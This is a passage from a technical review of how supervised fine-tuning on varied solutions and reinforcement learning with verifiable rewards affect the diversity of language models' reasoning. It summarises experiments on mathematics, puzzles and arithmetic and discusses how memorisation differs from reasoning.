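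No one counted the methods that the trained models used. After RLVR, correct solutions from the Qwen3 models trained on varied sets differed more in their pairs of neighbouring words, by 15% to 17% over the first 128 words of each solution but only 4% to 6% over the first 512. Some variety therefore survived RLVR, but it could be only variety of wording. It is still an assumption that training on varied solutions gives a model more methods it can use.

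### Varied selection against random selection

Random selection is a more practical baseline than the most uniform solutions available, since no developer would deliberately train on those. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random selection on three public collections of model-written solutions, picking 100,000 solutions from each. Their method gave a higher mean score after RLVR than random selection or any other selection method they tried.

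The relative gains over all these methods, including random selection, ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%, or 0.6 to 5.4 points for a model that scores 50%. On the same collections, models trained on the varied set outscored those trained on the similar set on every mathematics test, by 4.9 to 18.5 points. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested the models after 8 or 16 steps of RLVR in the comparison with similar solutions and after 64 in the comparison with random selection. Still, the difference in size suggests that much of the larger gap comes from the weakness of the similar set. A developer who now selects at random should expect a modest improvement from switching to a varied set.

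One of the other methods used the same fingerprints but skipped the clustering and kept adding the solution farthest from those already chosen, which should produce a set at least as spread out. On the collection OpenThoughts3, it did worse than the full method. Maximum variety therefore isn't the best target, perhaps because the most extreme solutions are often odd rather than inventive.

### Three solutions to each of 100 problems

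Ju and colleagues tested the trade-off between more problems and more solutions per problem on a much smaller scale, with 300 training examples. Their baseline was one random solution to each of 300 random problems. They compared this with three solutions to each of 100 problems, choosing both the problems and the solutions with Reasoning Path Divergence, their measure of differences in strategy. They ranked problems by how much their most distinctive solution differed, on average, from the others, then picked three solutions per problem that differed greatly from one another. They also tried 100 random problems with three random solutions each.

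The table averages their results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model over three sets of competition problems: the 2024 AIME (an American school competition), the hardest level of MATH-500, and Olympiad Bench.

| 300 training examples | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 35.3% | 58.3% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 32.8% | 59.3% |
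| 100 chosen problems, three chosen solutions each | 36.2% | 61.1% |

The chosen set raised pass@16 by 2.80 points over the baseline, while pass@1 was similar. The largest gain in pass@16 was 4.99 points on AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about one and a half problems. A smaller Qwen2.5 model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved on all three tests, which is more convincing than any single gain.

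Training on three random solutions to each of 100 random problems raised pass@16 by 1 point and lowered pass@1 by 2.5 points. Seeing fewer problems apparently made the model less reliable, while the extra solutions slightly increased its coverage.

On the MATH-500 problems, Ju and colleagues separated the choice of problems from the choice of solutions. When both were random, pass@16 was 77.24%. Deliberately choosing only the solutions added 0.19 points, choosing only the problems added 1.12, and choosing both added 2.05. With random problems, training on three well-chosen solutions to each gave 77.43%, the same as training on one random solution to each of 300 problems. Varied solutions thus helped only when the problems had different solutions to choose from. For most problems in their pool, the sampled solutions all followed one strategy, so no selection method could have found a second.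 But each of these differences is fewer than three problems out of 134.

Training on varied solutions made the model's own correct solutions slightly more varied on harder problems and slightly less varied on easier ones. On MATH-500 problems that it solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, its diversity score was 15.80, against 15.17 for the baseline model. On problems that it solved at least 13 times, its score was 12.62, against 13.30. Ju and colleagues think it makes sense for the model to explore on difficult problems and settle on one method for easy ones. The result fits poorly with the view that a model has to keep several routes to easy problems in order to solve harder ones, since coverage improved while variety on the easiest problems fell.

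The researchers then trained both models with RLVR on past AIME problems. The average lead in pass@16 hardly changed, at 2.9 points, but the lead in pass@1 grew from 0.9 to 2.6 points. One would expect this if training on varied solutions let the model occasionally solve more problems, and RLVR then made those successes more frequent.

### Fifty solutions to 10, 25 or 50 problems

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) found almost no difference between training on more problems and training on more solutions to each problem. They trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B on 50 long solutions written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They varied how many problems the solutions covered, then tested the model on 256 competition problems with 64 attempts at each.

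| 50 training solutions | Average accuracy of one attempt | Accuracy of a majority vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 problems, five solutions each | 21.19% | 33.20% |
| 25 problems, two solutions each | 20.87% | 33.59% |
| 50 problems, one solution each | 19.29% | 33.59% |

The majority-vote scores differ by a single problem. Single-attempt accuracy was slightly higher with fewer problems, so repeating problems at least did no harm.

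Dataset size explains part of the contrast with Ju and colleagues. Fifty examples can't teach a model much mathematics, and Du and colleagues argue that they shift it towards long, exploratory reasoning. Their other results support this. Fifty solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, scoring 21.21% on a single attempt, while fifty solutions written by experienced human problem-solvers gave only 3.9% to 5.5%, depending on the version. If a model mainly learns the form of the solutions, it shouldn't matter much whether they cover many problems or show several ways of solving a few. But 300 examples is also a small number, so dataset size can't be the whole explanation.

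The two studies also measured different things. A majority vote counts a problem as solved only if the right answer is the most common one. If a new method gives the right answer in 3 of 64 attempts, it usually won't change the vote, but the problem counts as solved under pass@64. Du and colleagues didn't report pass@k for k above 1, where Ju and colleagues found most of their gain. On pass@1, both studies found only small differences between training on more problems and training on more solutions per problem.

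The choice of solutions matters too. Du and colleagues kept solutions with correct final answers and roughly matched their length, but they didn't select solutions that used different methods. One model wrote them all, so the five solutions to a problem could easily share one strategy. Ju and colleagues' closest match is the set with three random solutions to each of 100 random problems. Training on it gave a pass@16 of 77.24% on MATH-500, no better than the baseline's 77.43%. The two studies are therefore compatible, because extra solutions did little when nobody had chosen them to differ but may add some coverage when they do differ.

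Solution length had a larger effect than the number of problems. Du and colleagues kept the same 50 problems, with one solution each, and raised the average solution length from about 2,400 tokens to about 6,000. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 19.67% to 23.30%, and majority-vote accuracy rose from 26.95% to 34.77%. Zhang and colleagues matched the number of solutions in their varied and similar sets, but they don't list length among the matched features. If the varied sets contained longer solutions, the extra length could explain some of their advantage.

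### Learning from problems the model already solves

A model learns nothing from saturated problems under ordinary RLVR, but its correct solutions to them still differ. Hiss and colleagues tested whether those differences could help a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with harder problems. They trained it on sums that it got right on all eight attempts. These sums had three to six terms of three to six digits, excluding sums of six six-digit terms. The test used 200 sums with six to ten terms of six to ten digits.

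Their most successful method ranks the eight correct solutions to each sum. It trains the model to imitate the top one and penalises the model whenever it gives a lower-ranked solution a higher average probability per token than a higher-ranked one. The researchers tried three ways of ranking. The first used the model's own pairwise comparisons of its solutions, the second used comparisons by a 30-billion-parameter model, and the third used token entropy, favouring the solutions in which the model had been most certain of each token.

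| Training on the easier sums | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.63% | 51.50% |
| Plain SFT on correct solutions | 14.62% | 51.00% |
| Ranked by the model itself | 18.75% | 56.00% |
| Ranked by the larger model | 19.69% | 58.00% |
| Ranked by certainty | 22.35% | 59.25% |

This is clear evidence that training on saturated problems can help with harder ones, but much weaker evidence that variety helps. The method needs several solutions to each problem because it works by ranking them and favouring some over others. Imitating the correct solutions without ranking them helped much less. The solutions probably didn't take different routes to the answer either. In the example that Hiss and colleagues print, both solutions to 381 − 706 − 602 + 383 go through −325 and −927, and they differ mainly in that one begins with a muddled paragraph about the order of operations.

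Selection for quality is therefore the better explanation, though it may not account for the whole gain. The model's own rankings barely agreed with the larger model's (average correlation 0.15), yet training on them gave 4.1 points more than plain SFT. Some of the benefit may come from concentrating on one solution per sum, whichever it is. A run with random rankings would have tested this, but the results for sums don't include one.

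Hiss and colleagues did include random rankings on GSM8K, and accuracy there depended heavily on the quality of the ranking. The untrained model scored 67.8% on a single attempt, and plain SFT gave 68.1%. The method above gave 70.5% with rankings based on certainty, 64.6% with random rankings and 55.4% with the model's own rankings, which tended to disagree with the larger model's. A different method, which contrasts only the best and worst solutions, gave 75.5% with the larger model's rankings, 71.2% with rankings based on certainty and 67.7% with random rankings.

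Certainty isn't a reliable guide to quality in every model. Favouring high-certainty solutions lowered GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 82.1% when the researchers started from a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions. They suggest that such a model is already very certain of its tokens, so increasing its certainty further no longer selects better solutions. They also warn that training for certainty may reduce the diversity of solutions. The rise in pass@8 on the longer sums doesn't rule this out, because higher single-attempt accuracy can raise pass@8 even if the solutions become less varied.

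### More problems or more solutions?

Zhang and colleagues varied both the range of problems and the range of solutions in one experiment. For SFT, they used solutions from one, six or twelve models to puzzles from either 16 or 399 generators, keeping the total number of solutions fixed. They then used Enigmata for both RLVR and testing. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using solutions from twelve models instead of one raised pass@64 by about 18 points with either set of generators. Using 399 generators instead of 16 added at most 6.4 points when the number of models supplying solutions was held constant, and less than half a point when there were twelve.

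At face value, these results favour more ways of solving problems over more kinds of problem, but some of the added writers' solutions may also have been better. The single writer was a model with 8 billion parameters, while the twelve included three with 32 billion. In other runs with a smaller Qwen3 model, average pass@1 on mathematics was 30.4% with two writers and 21.5% with five. If variety were the main cause, training on solutions from five writers should have worked at least as well as training on solutions from two.

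In a closer comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on twelve solutions to each training puzzle, written either by twelve models or by a single model. After RLVR, it solved 44 of 125 Enigmata puzzles within 64 attempts when twelve models had written the solutions, and 35 when one had. Without SFT, it solved 16. Most of the improvement came from training on solutions at all, and using twelve writers instead of one added nine puzzles.

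The best number of solutions per problem is probably small. Ju and colleagues kept the total at 300 examples and tried two to five chosen solutions per problem. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, pass@16 was 78.0% with two solutions, 79.3% with three, 79.1% with four and 78.5% with five, against 77.4% for a baseline with one random solution to each of 300 problems. With five solutions per problem, the model trained on only 60 problems and still did slightly better than the baseline. The differences are too small to establish that three is best, but they suggest that a developer can use far fewer problems, with more solutions to each, without lowering pass@16, provided that the problems and solutions are well chosen.

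The difficulty of the problems can matter more than either number. Hiss and colleagues also trained their model on long sums that it got right at most a quarter of the time. Plain SFT on its own correct solutions to these sums gave a pass@1 of 30.2%, compared with 14.6% from easy sums and 22.4% from the best ranking of easy solutions. The long training sums had an advantage because they resembled the test sums. But a developer who has such problems, with answers that a program can check, would still do better to train on them first, since extra solutions to easy problems are most valuable when harder problems are scarce.

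## Evidence from reinforcement learning: how variety is lost and what happens when it is kept

During reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model's attempts at a problem usually grow more alike, even though every correct answer earns the same reward.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose a model solves a problem by route A in 50% of its attempts and by route B in 30%, and fails in the other 20%. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.8, so both routes beat the average by 0.2. But training can reinforce a route only in the attempts that use it. In a simplified version of RLVR with just these three outcomes, the raw score of each outcome changes by its share of the attempts times the difference between its reward and the average:

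- route A: 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.10
- route B: 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06
- failure: 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16

After one such step, the model uses A in 53% of its attempts and B in 31%. Both routes are now more common and failures are rarer, but A's lead over B has grown, and the next step starts from that larger lead.

d'Aliberti and colleagues describe this feedback loop and explain why it is hard to reverse. As a solution mode becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a group of attempts and its expected effect on training fall towards zero.

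Chance in sampling can make a model favor one kind of correct answer over another that started out equally likely. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a model that chooses among 300 possible responses. Forty were correct, split into two modes of equal size and probability. The modes stayed equally likely with unlimited samples, but their probabilities diverged with groups of 8, 16 or 32 attempts, generally more in smaller groups. In a larger set of 900 runs, some with unequal modes, 92.4% reached a point where one mode would appear less than once per group on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

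The loss of variety comes from how the model is optimized, not from the training objective itself. RLVR often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the ideal solution under that objective keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions.

Real models also lose variety in training. d'Aliberti and colleagues measured mode diversity (the chance that two correct solutions belong to different modes) on ModeBench before and after RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three methods on five kinds of task, and mode diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, each averaged over five training runs. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, but as few as 22 after one of the methods. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that the variety of wording, logic and meaning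 declined steadily during RLVR under two algorithms.

### Where in a solution the narrowing happens

Zhou and Li traced the loss of variety to the beginning of the solution. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown. Between training steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but pass@256 fell from 59.6% to 38.5%. The share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. On the 58 puzzles that the model could solve at both steps, this share fell from 56.4% to 28.6%, so the loss wasn't confined to puzzles it could no longer solve.

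To find where the change occurred, they took 1,530 valid solutions from a solver program and calculated how likely the model was to write each token at step 25 and at step 275. Between those steps, the average token before the first arithmetic operation became about 90 times less likely, while the average token after it became only about 1.3 times less likely. On a logarithmic scale, the change per token was 16 times larger in this opening than after it, and 11 times larger in a second model, trained with group-relative RLVR. These are averages per token, but a Countdown solution has only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation after the opening, so the opening probably accounts for most of the total change too.

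At step 275, the model could still finish solutions that it rarely or never started on its own. It produced a solution from a specified family (solutions that begin with a given number and operation) in 1.8% of attempts. When Zhou and Li supplied that number and operation, it succeeded in 21.2% of attempts, compared with 11.3% in the same test at step 50. They also found 28 families that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When given the opening, it completed solutions from these families 52.9% of the time at step 275 and 47.5% at step 50.

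By step 275, after losing openings, the model could no longer solve 33 puzzles that it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 attempts at each. Inserting a workable opening into its failed attempts at these puzzles produced a valid solution of the specified kind 17.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% for a benchmark based on listing the possible continuations. This is good evidence that a model with fewer routes solves fewer problems. But these puzzles had three or four numbers, like the ones in training, so the experiment doesn't show that the lost routes would have helped with larger puzzles.

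It also weakens the case for keeping every route in use, because a route the model no longer starts may be easy to recover. Asking for a different method raised the share of solutions found by only 1.4 percentage points, but blending some of the model's later layers with their weights from step 50 raised it from 11.1% to 15.2%, with no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, Zhou and Li gave the RLVR version of a model first calculations that the untrained version had used but the RLVR version had dropped. It then reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH-500.

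SFT doesn't have the same effect if the data are varied. When Zhou and Li trained models on one solution to each Countdown puzzle, the models found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new puzzles. With eight solutions per puzzle, they found 76.6%.

### The loss spreads to unsolved problems

Song and colleagues treated an RLVR run as one long series of attempts. For example, a model that attempts each question 16 times per pass through the data has made 160 attempts at each question after ten passes. They compared the number of questions solved at least once during training with the number the original model solves in the same number of attempts without RLVR. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, with questions from two mathematics training sets, an easy one with 7,500 questions and a harder one with 3,840.

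The model trained with RLVR solved new questions faster than the model without RLVR at first, but it then slowed down and ended up solving fewer questions in the same number of attempts.

This couldn't happen, apart from chance, if training on one question had no effect on the others. A question causes no update while every attempt at it fails, so the model would keep answering it as the untrained model does, with the same chance of eventually succeeding. Once the model solves a question, it counts as solved whatever happens later. RLVR would therefore do at least as well as the untrained model.

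Song and colleagues counted a model's distinct final answers and found fewer under RLVR, including on questions the model had not yet answered correctly. Training on solved questions must therefore have changed how the model answered unsolved ones, apparently by making it concentrate on a few answers there too.

Part of the difference in answers could be an artefact, because RLVR and the untrained model left different sets of questions unsolved. That can't explain why RLVR solved fewer questions. Guessing might partly explain that, since only final answers are checked and a model that tries more answers will more often be right by luck.

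The experiment shows that a loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones. It doesn't show that adding variety on easy problems teaches a model to solve hard ones, because preventing the loss might only preserve successes that the untrained model would have had anyway. Song and colleagues counted different final answers, not different methods, so we don't know whether the model lost methods or just guessed fewer different answers.

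### Rewarding rare answers

To counter the narrowing, Song and colleagues added a bonus for answers that the model had rarely given to a question. An answer that has appeared N times earns 1/√N, so the bonus is 1 the first time, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. With the bonus, the model solved more training questions, but its test results didn't consistently improve, perhaps because the bonus kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong.

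Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns extra reward for its first three appearances and a penalty after the fourth. The researchers switched the bonus off whenever every attempt in a group was correct, so that it wouldn't penalise the model for repeating a right answer. A second method penalised answers that other attempts in the same group had also given, regardless of how often those answers had appeared before.

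They tested the models on MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems, with three training runs per method. On average, both methods beat ordinary RLVR at nearly every k from 1 to 32, improving both single-attempt accuracy and coverage. The penalty for repetition within a group better preserved pass@k at large k late in training. Some of the competition problems are harder than most of the training questions, but the averages don't show whether the gains came from those harder problems.

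The bonuses probably worked by widening the search for the right answer rather than by teaching second routes to it. Two routes to the same answer count as a repetition, and a new wrong answer earns the same bonus as a new right one. In one comparison, the penalty for repetition raised the number of distinct answers in eight attempts from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions but left it at 2.3 on solved ones.

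### Rehearsing one example of each solution

The replay method of d'Aliberti and colleagues acts on routes more directly, at least on tasks where different modes are different routes. The model trains again on one stored example of each mode it has found. A route it has used only once is replayed as much as one it has used 500 times, even if the rare route never appears in its attempts again.

Re:Max combines replay with MaxRL, an existing RLVR method. Compared with Dr. GRPO, a more common method, Re:Max gave a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters a 90% higher pass@8 and 1.9 times the effective number of modes, averaged over the five ModeBench tasks. This comparison changes the RLVR method as well as adding replay, but replay also raised pass@8 and mode diversity when the method stayed the same, for models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters.

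It is less clear that the variety caused the gain in accuracy. In another comparison, the researchers kept the same stored solutions but rehearsed each mode in proportion to how often the model had found it. Rehearsing all modes equally preserved more of them. In graph colouring, it preserved about 0.6 more modes per problem and raised pass@8 by 6.6 points, but averaged over all the tasks, correctness did not differ. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from rehearsing past successes at all, while equal weighting mainly adds variety.

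The gains also appeared on harder versions of the tasks. But the researchers trained and tested each model at the same difficulty level, so this shows that replay works on harder problems. It doesn't show whether variety on easy problems carries over to them. In one test, the researchers changed the task after training. They took eight of a model's answers, removed an option from the problem, such as one colour or one ingredient, and checked whether any of the answers was still valid. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left, which is useful, but the test didn't measure whether they could solve harder problems.

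Li, Galhotra and Cardie filled their store before RLVR began. They sampled 128 attempts at each training problem from the untrained model and kept a few correct solutions that differed as much as possible from each other. During RLVR, the model rehearsed a stored solution only if its probability of producing that solution had fallen below the untrained model's. The table shows average results on six mathematics tests for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters.

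| Training | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 44.2% |
| Ordinary RLVR | 24.8% | 45.4% |
| RLVR with replay | 24.9% | 46.9% |
| RLVR with four other diversity methods | 5.3% to 24.0% | 18.9% to 45.1% |

Replay left pass@1 almost unchanged and raised pass@8 by 1.5 points. Most of that increase came from one 40-problem test, where the model solved three more problems with replay. On OlympiadBench, pass@8 was 28.7% with replay and 28.9% without it.

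Encouraging variety does not always help. The four methods in the last row encouraged variety among the model's current attempts, and all four scored below ordinary RLVR on both measures. The worst of them did much better on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where its pass@1 was slightly higher than ordinary RLVR's (38.5% against 37.9%), so the harm may depend on the model and the settings.

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, link narrowing to a more serious problem, a sudden collapse in accuracy late in training. They argue that RLVR concentrates on one strategy per problem, while accuracy across many problems requires a minimum range of strategies. To prevent the collapse, they use another model to suggest several methods for each training problem. The model being trained makes a separate group of attempts for each suggestion, and a penalty keeps any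 one method from getting too far ahead of the others. At test time, the model has to generate a method without suggestions. They report gains of up to 13.4 points over other RLVR methods on tests that include recent competition mathematics.

The suggestions can introduce methods that the model would not have found, so these gains don't isolate the benefit of keeping variety. Giving few different answers to each problem doesn't have to cause a collapse either, since GPT-5.6 Sol coloured every graph correctly while giving hardly more than one colouring per problem.

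### A novelty bonus and harder mathematics

Most of these experiments tested models on problems much like those they were trained on. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tested transfer between much less similar problems, from logic puzzles to olympiad mathematics. They started from an OLMo-3 model with 7 billion parameters that had already learned mathematics. They then trained it on only four kinds of grid puzzle, first with SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions and then with RLVR.

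One version of the RLVR stage added a novelty bonus to the reward for correct solutions only. To calculate it, a program found the 100 tokens in a solution that the model would have been least likely to write before RLVR, and averaged how surprising they were. It then compared this average with those of the other correct solutions to the same puzzle. The most surprising solutions gained up to 0.2 in reward, and the most predictable lost up to 0.2.

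The table gives results for OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, and the 2025 AIME, an easier competition with 30 problems.

| Training | OlymMATH-Hard pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard pass@32 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| SFT on puzzles | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| SFT, then ordinary RLVR | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
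| SFT, then RLVR with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

On the hard set, the bonus raised pass@32 by 7 points but pass@1 by only 0.4 points, or 13 more correct attempts out of 3,200. With the bonus, the model could occasionally solve a few more problems, but it was not much more reliable. The two RLVR versions scored about the same on the AIME and on an easier set of olympiad problems.

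Given 32 attempts per problem, both versions solved the same 20 of the 100 hard problems. Only the version with the bonus solved another 16, only the ordinary version solved another 9, and neither solved the remaining 55. If the bonus made no difference, each version would be equally likely to be the only one to solve each of those 25 problems, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur about 23% of the time. The version with the bonus succeeded in just 24 of 512 attempts on its 16 problems, so a fresh sample would probably produce a somewhat different list of solved problems. For that version, the researchers also used the checkpoint with the best mathematics results, which could make it look better than it is.

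If the effect is real, a plausible explanation is that the bonus keeps the model trying other approaches. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label each part of a written solution, for example as calculating, checking, proposing a hypothesis or backtracking. On the hard problems, ordinary RLVR on puzzles lengthened the runs of calculating and checking, but reduced hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per solution and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, hypotheses fell only to 1.2 and backtracking stayed at 0.41. A model gains little from backtracking on puzzles if it usually picks the right approach, but its first approach is more likely to fail on an olympiad problem.

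The direct evidence for this explanation is thin. On the 16 problems, a sequence that combined a hypothesis with backtracking appeared in 3 of the 24 correct solutions and 8 of the 488 failures. The bonus also didn't help everywhere. On new puzzles of one training type, Bridges, the trained model's accuracy was 46.0% with the bonus and 79.5% without it, although accuracy was higher with the bonus on two of the other types. On the *OMEGA* problems that need a different strategy from the familiar one, pass@32 was 43% after SFT, 42% after ordinary RLVR and 45% with the bonus.

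This is still the closest of these interventions to a test of whether variety helps with harder problems, because the mathematics differed greatly from the training puzzles. The result suggests that variety helps, but it rests on one model and a difference of seven problems. The bonus also seems to have preserved a general habit of trying another approach, rather than several particular ways of solving each puzzle.

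### Does RLVR add abilities or only sharpen existing ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR does not teach models entirely new methods, which would make losing old ones matter more. They compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points higher than the RLVR version at 128 attempts.

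Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions it could solve. The untrained model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 questions, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at producing solutions it could already find, while SFT on a stronger model's solutions can add new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports related evidence that RLVR changed the probabilities of a model's final outputs but not how the model internally represented arithmetic errors.

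One reply is that a fall in pass@k at large k doesn't mean the model has learned nothing new. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, and RLVR raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99% to 61%. Pass@256 on the first problem was already almost perfect, so even a huge improvement there barely raises the average, and the decline on the second problem pulls it down.

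Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, develop this argument. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, which already gives a pass@256 of almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise the score, but it can still narrow the model's answers to other problems. (One success in eight can also come from a problem with a much lower true success rate, so the argument is weaker for very hard problems.)

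After training for 20 passes over the MATH training set, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because a model will sometimes solve a very hard problem in one set of 256 attempts and not in another.

A second experiment avoids much of this difficulty. When Chen and colleagues restricted updates to problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult tests. Training on problems with more successes lowered pass@256, and higher success rates led to larger declines. Under group-relative scoring, a group with only failures provides no training signal, but here each failure had a reward of −1, which presumably made the model less likely to repeat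 what it had just tried. RLVR can extend the range of problems a model solves, but repeated practice on problems it already solves can hide the gain.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar account. Models rely on features they had before RLVR, so they improve mostly on easy problems. Learning hard problems extends their range but also makes them forget some easy ones. Forgetting is worst in subjects where the model has already had a lot of training, so pass@k is more likely to rise on unfamiliar tasks.

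Experiments on new tasks support this. Sun, Cao and colleagues succeeded with RLVR on the Manufactoria puzzles, where it needed partial credit early on. In another experiment, ordinary RLVR on grid puzzles raised pass@32 on olympiad problems from 23% to 29%, though the difference was only six problems.

Yue and colleagues named continued scaling as one way RLVR might go further. More passes over the same problems don't seem to be enough. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Longer training can work better if the problems change as the model improves. Cai and colleagues raised pass@256 with such a curriculum, although a teacher model's solutions also helped.

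The training a model receives before RLVR may also matter. Zhou and Li tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that went straight from pre-training to RLVR. During RLVR, its pass@1 across six mathematics tests rose from 37.9% to 51.0%, but its pass@64 rose only from 75.4% to 76.0%, and its first calculations became much less varied. An OLMo-3 model of the same size went through SFT and then training on preferred answers before RLVR. Between the end of SFT and the end of RLVR, its pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.1% to 82.8%, with little loss of variety in the first calculation. The two models also differ in their data and training settings, so the extra stages may not explain the different results. But the OLMo-3 results show that large gains in accuracy don't require a large loss of variety.

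The remaining reply comes from Setlur and Kumar, who argue in a Carnegie Mellon University blog post that RLVR can go beyond sharpening when it teaches a model to combine skills it already has in long chains of steps. For example, a model that is better at checking answers than at finding them can propose an answer, check it and revise it several times. Longer chains succeed more often, so training reinforces them. Setlur and Kumar accept that RLVR mostly sharpens existing behaviour when training limits responses to a few thousand tokens, uses a narrow set of problems and rewards only the final answer. In their earlier work, models trained this way rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in 256 attempts, while models rewarded for intermediate steps solved many of them.

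Sharpening is hard to distinguish from discovery when a solution chains many steps together. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and the untrained model picks the right step half the time. It would complete the solution about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the chance to 90% per step, the model succeeds in about 4% of attempts. The untrained model could already take every step, but in practice it would never have solved the problem.

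## Reasoning and memory: definitions and tests of behaviour

When a trained model solves a problem that it used to fail, it may have worked out the answer, or training may have helped it retrieve an answer stored during pre-training. The difference matters for the argument about variety because a method learned on easy problems, unlike a stored answer, can carry over to harder ones.

### From recall to reasoning

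Nearly every solution uses both memory and reasoning, so solutions fall along a range, depending on how much of the solution the model has stored and how much it works out. The table places one arithmetic problem at each of five points on this range.

| How the model answers | Problem | What it has stored | What it works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a text | Continue a famous textbook exercise on adding the numbers from 1 to 100 | The wording | Nothing |
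| Recalling an answer | 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 100 | 5,050 | Nothing |
| Filling in a familiar template | 1 + 2 + 3 + … + 80 | The formula n(n + 1)/2 | 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 |
| Applying a remembered procedure to new particulars | 17 + 24 + 31 + … + 353 | Count the terms, then multiply by the average of the first and last | 49 × 185 = 9,065 |
| Combining procedures in a new way | Add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 5 | How to add evenly spaced numbers; how to correct for double counting | 5,050 − 1,683 − 1,050 + 315 = 2,632 |

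(In the last problem, subtracting the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5 removes the multiples of 15 twice, so one has to add them back once.)

The range describes how a model reaches an answer, not how hard the problem is. A model may recall 2,632 if it has often seen the last problem, and it can get 5,050 by adding even if it has never seen the sum from 1 to 100, so the answer alone doesn't show how the model got it.

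Applying a remembered procedure is still reasoning. If it weren't, very little human mathematics would count as reasoning. To add 17 + 24 + 31 + … + 353, a model has to remember how to count evenly spaced terms and how to multiply, but it has to work out the total, 9,065, from the numbers in the problem unless it has encountered this exact sum before. If the last term becomes 360, the same steps give 50 terms with an average of 188.5, and the total is 9,425.

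Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, divide the range from memorisation to reasoning into three parts. Memorisation is near-exact reproduction of a text seen in training. "Comprehension" is answering from learned associations that still hold when the wording changes, such as the link between "where the people were" and "populated areas" in one multiple-choice question. Reasoning is a search in which each intermediate result determines the next step and when to stop.

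Euclid's method for finding a highest common factor fits this definition of reasoning. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until the remainder is zero. This takes three divisions for 1,071 and 462, but six for 1,071 and 460. A model can have the whole method stored, but the number of steps still depends on the two numbers. The sum ending in 353 always takes the same few operations, so Nwadike and colleagues' definition, read strictly, would exclude it. Their boundary therefore splits the category that the table calls applying a remembered procedure. The broader definition is more useful here, because a short calculation can carry over to a harder problem just as a long one can.

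Their definition does explain why written steps matter. A model produces each token with a fixed number of layers of computation, which limits how many steps it can do without writing anything down. If it writes down intermediate results, it can build on them. In an idealised analysis that Nwadike and colleagues cite, a model that writes a given number of steps can carry out any computation of that many steps. A test that allows only a brief answer may therefore measure something quite different from one that allows many written steps.

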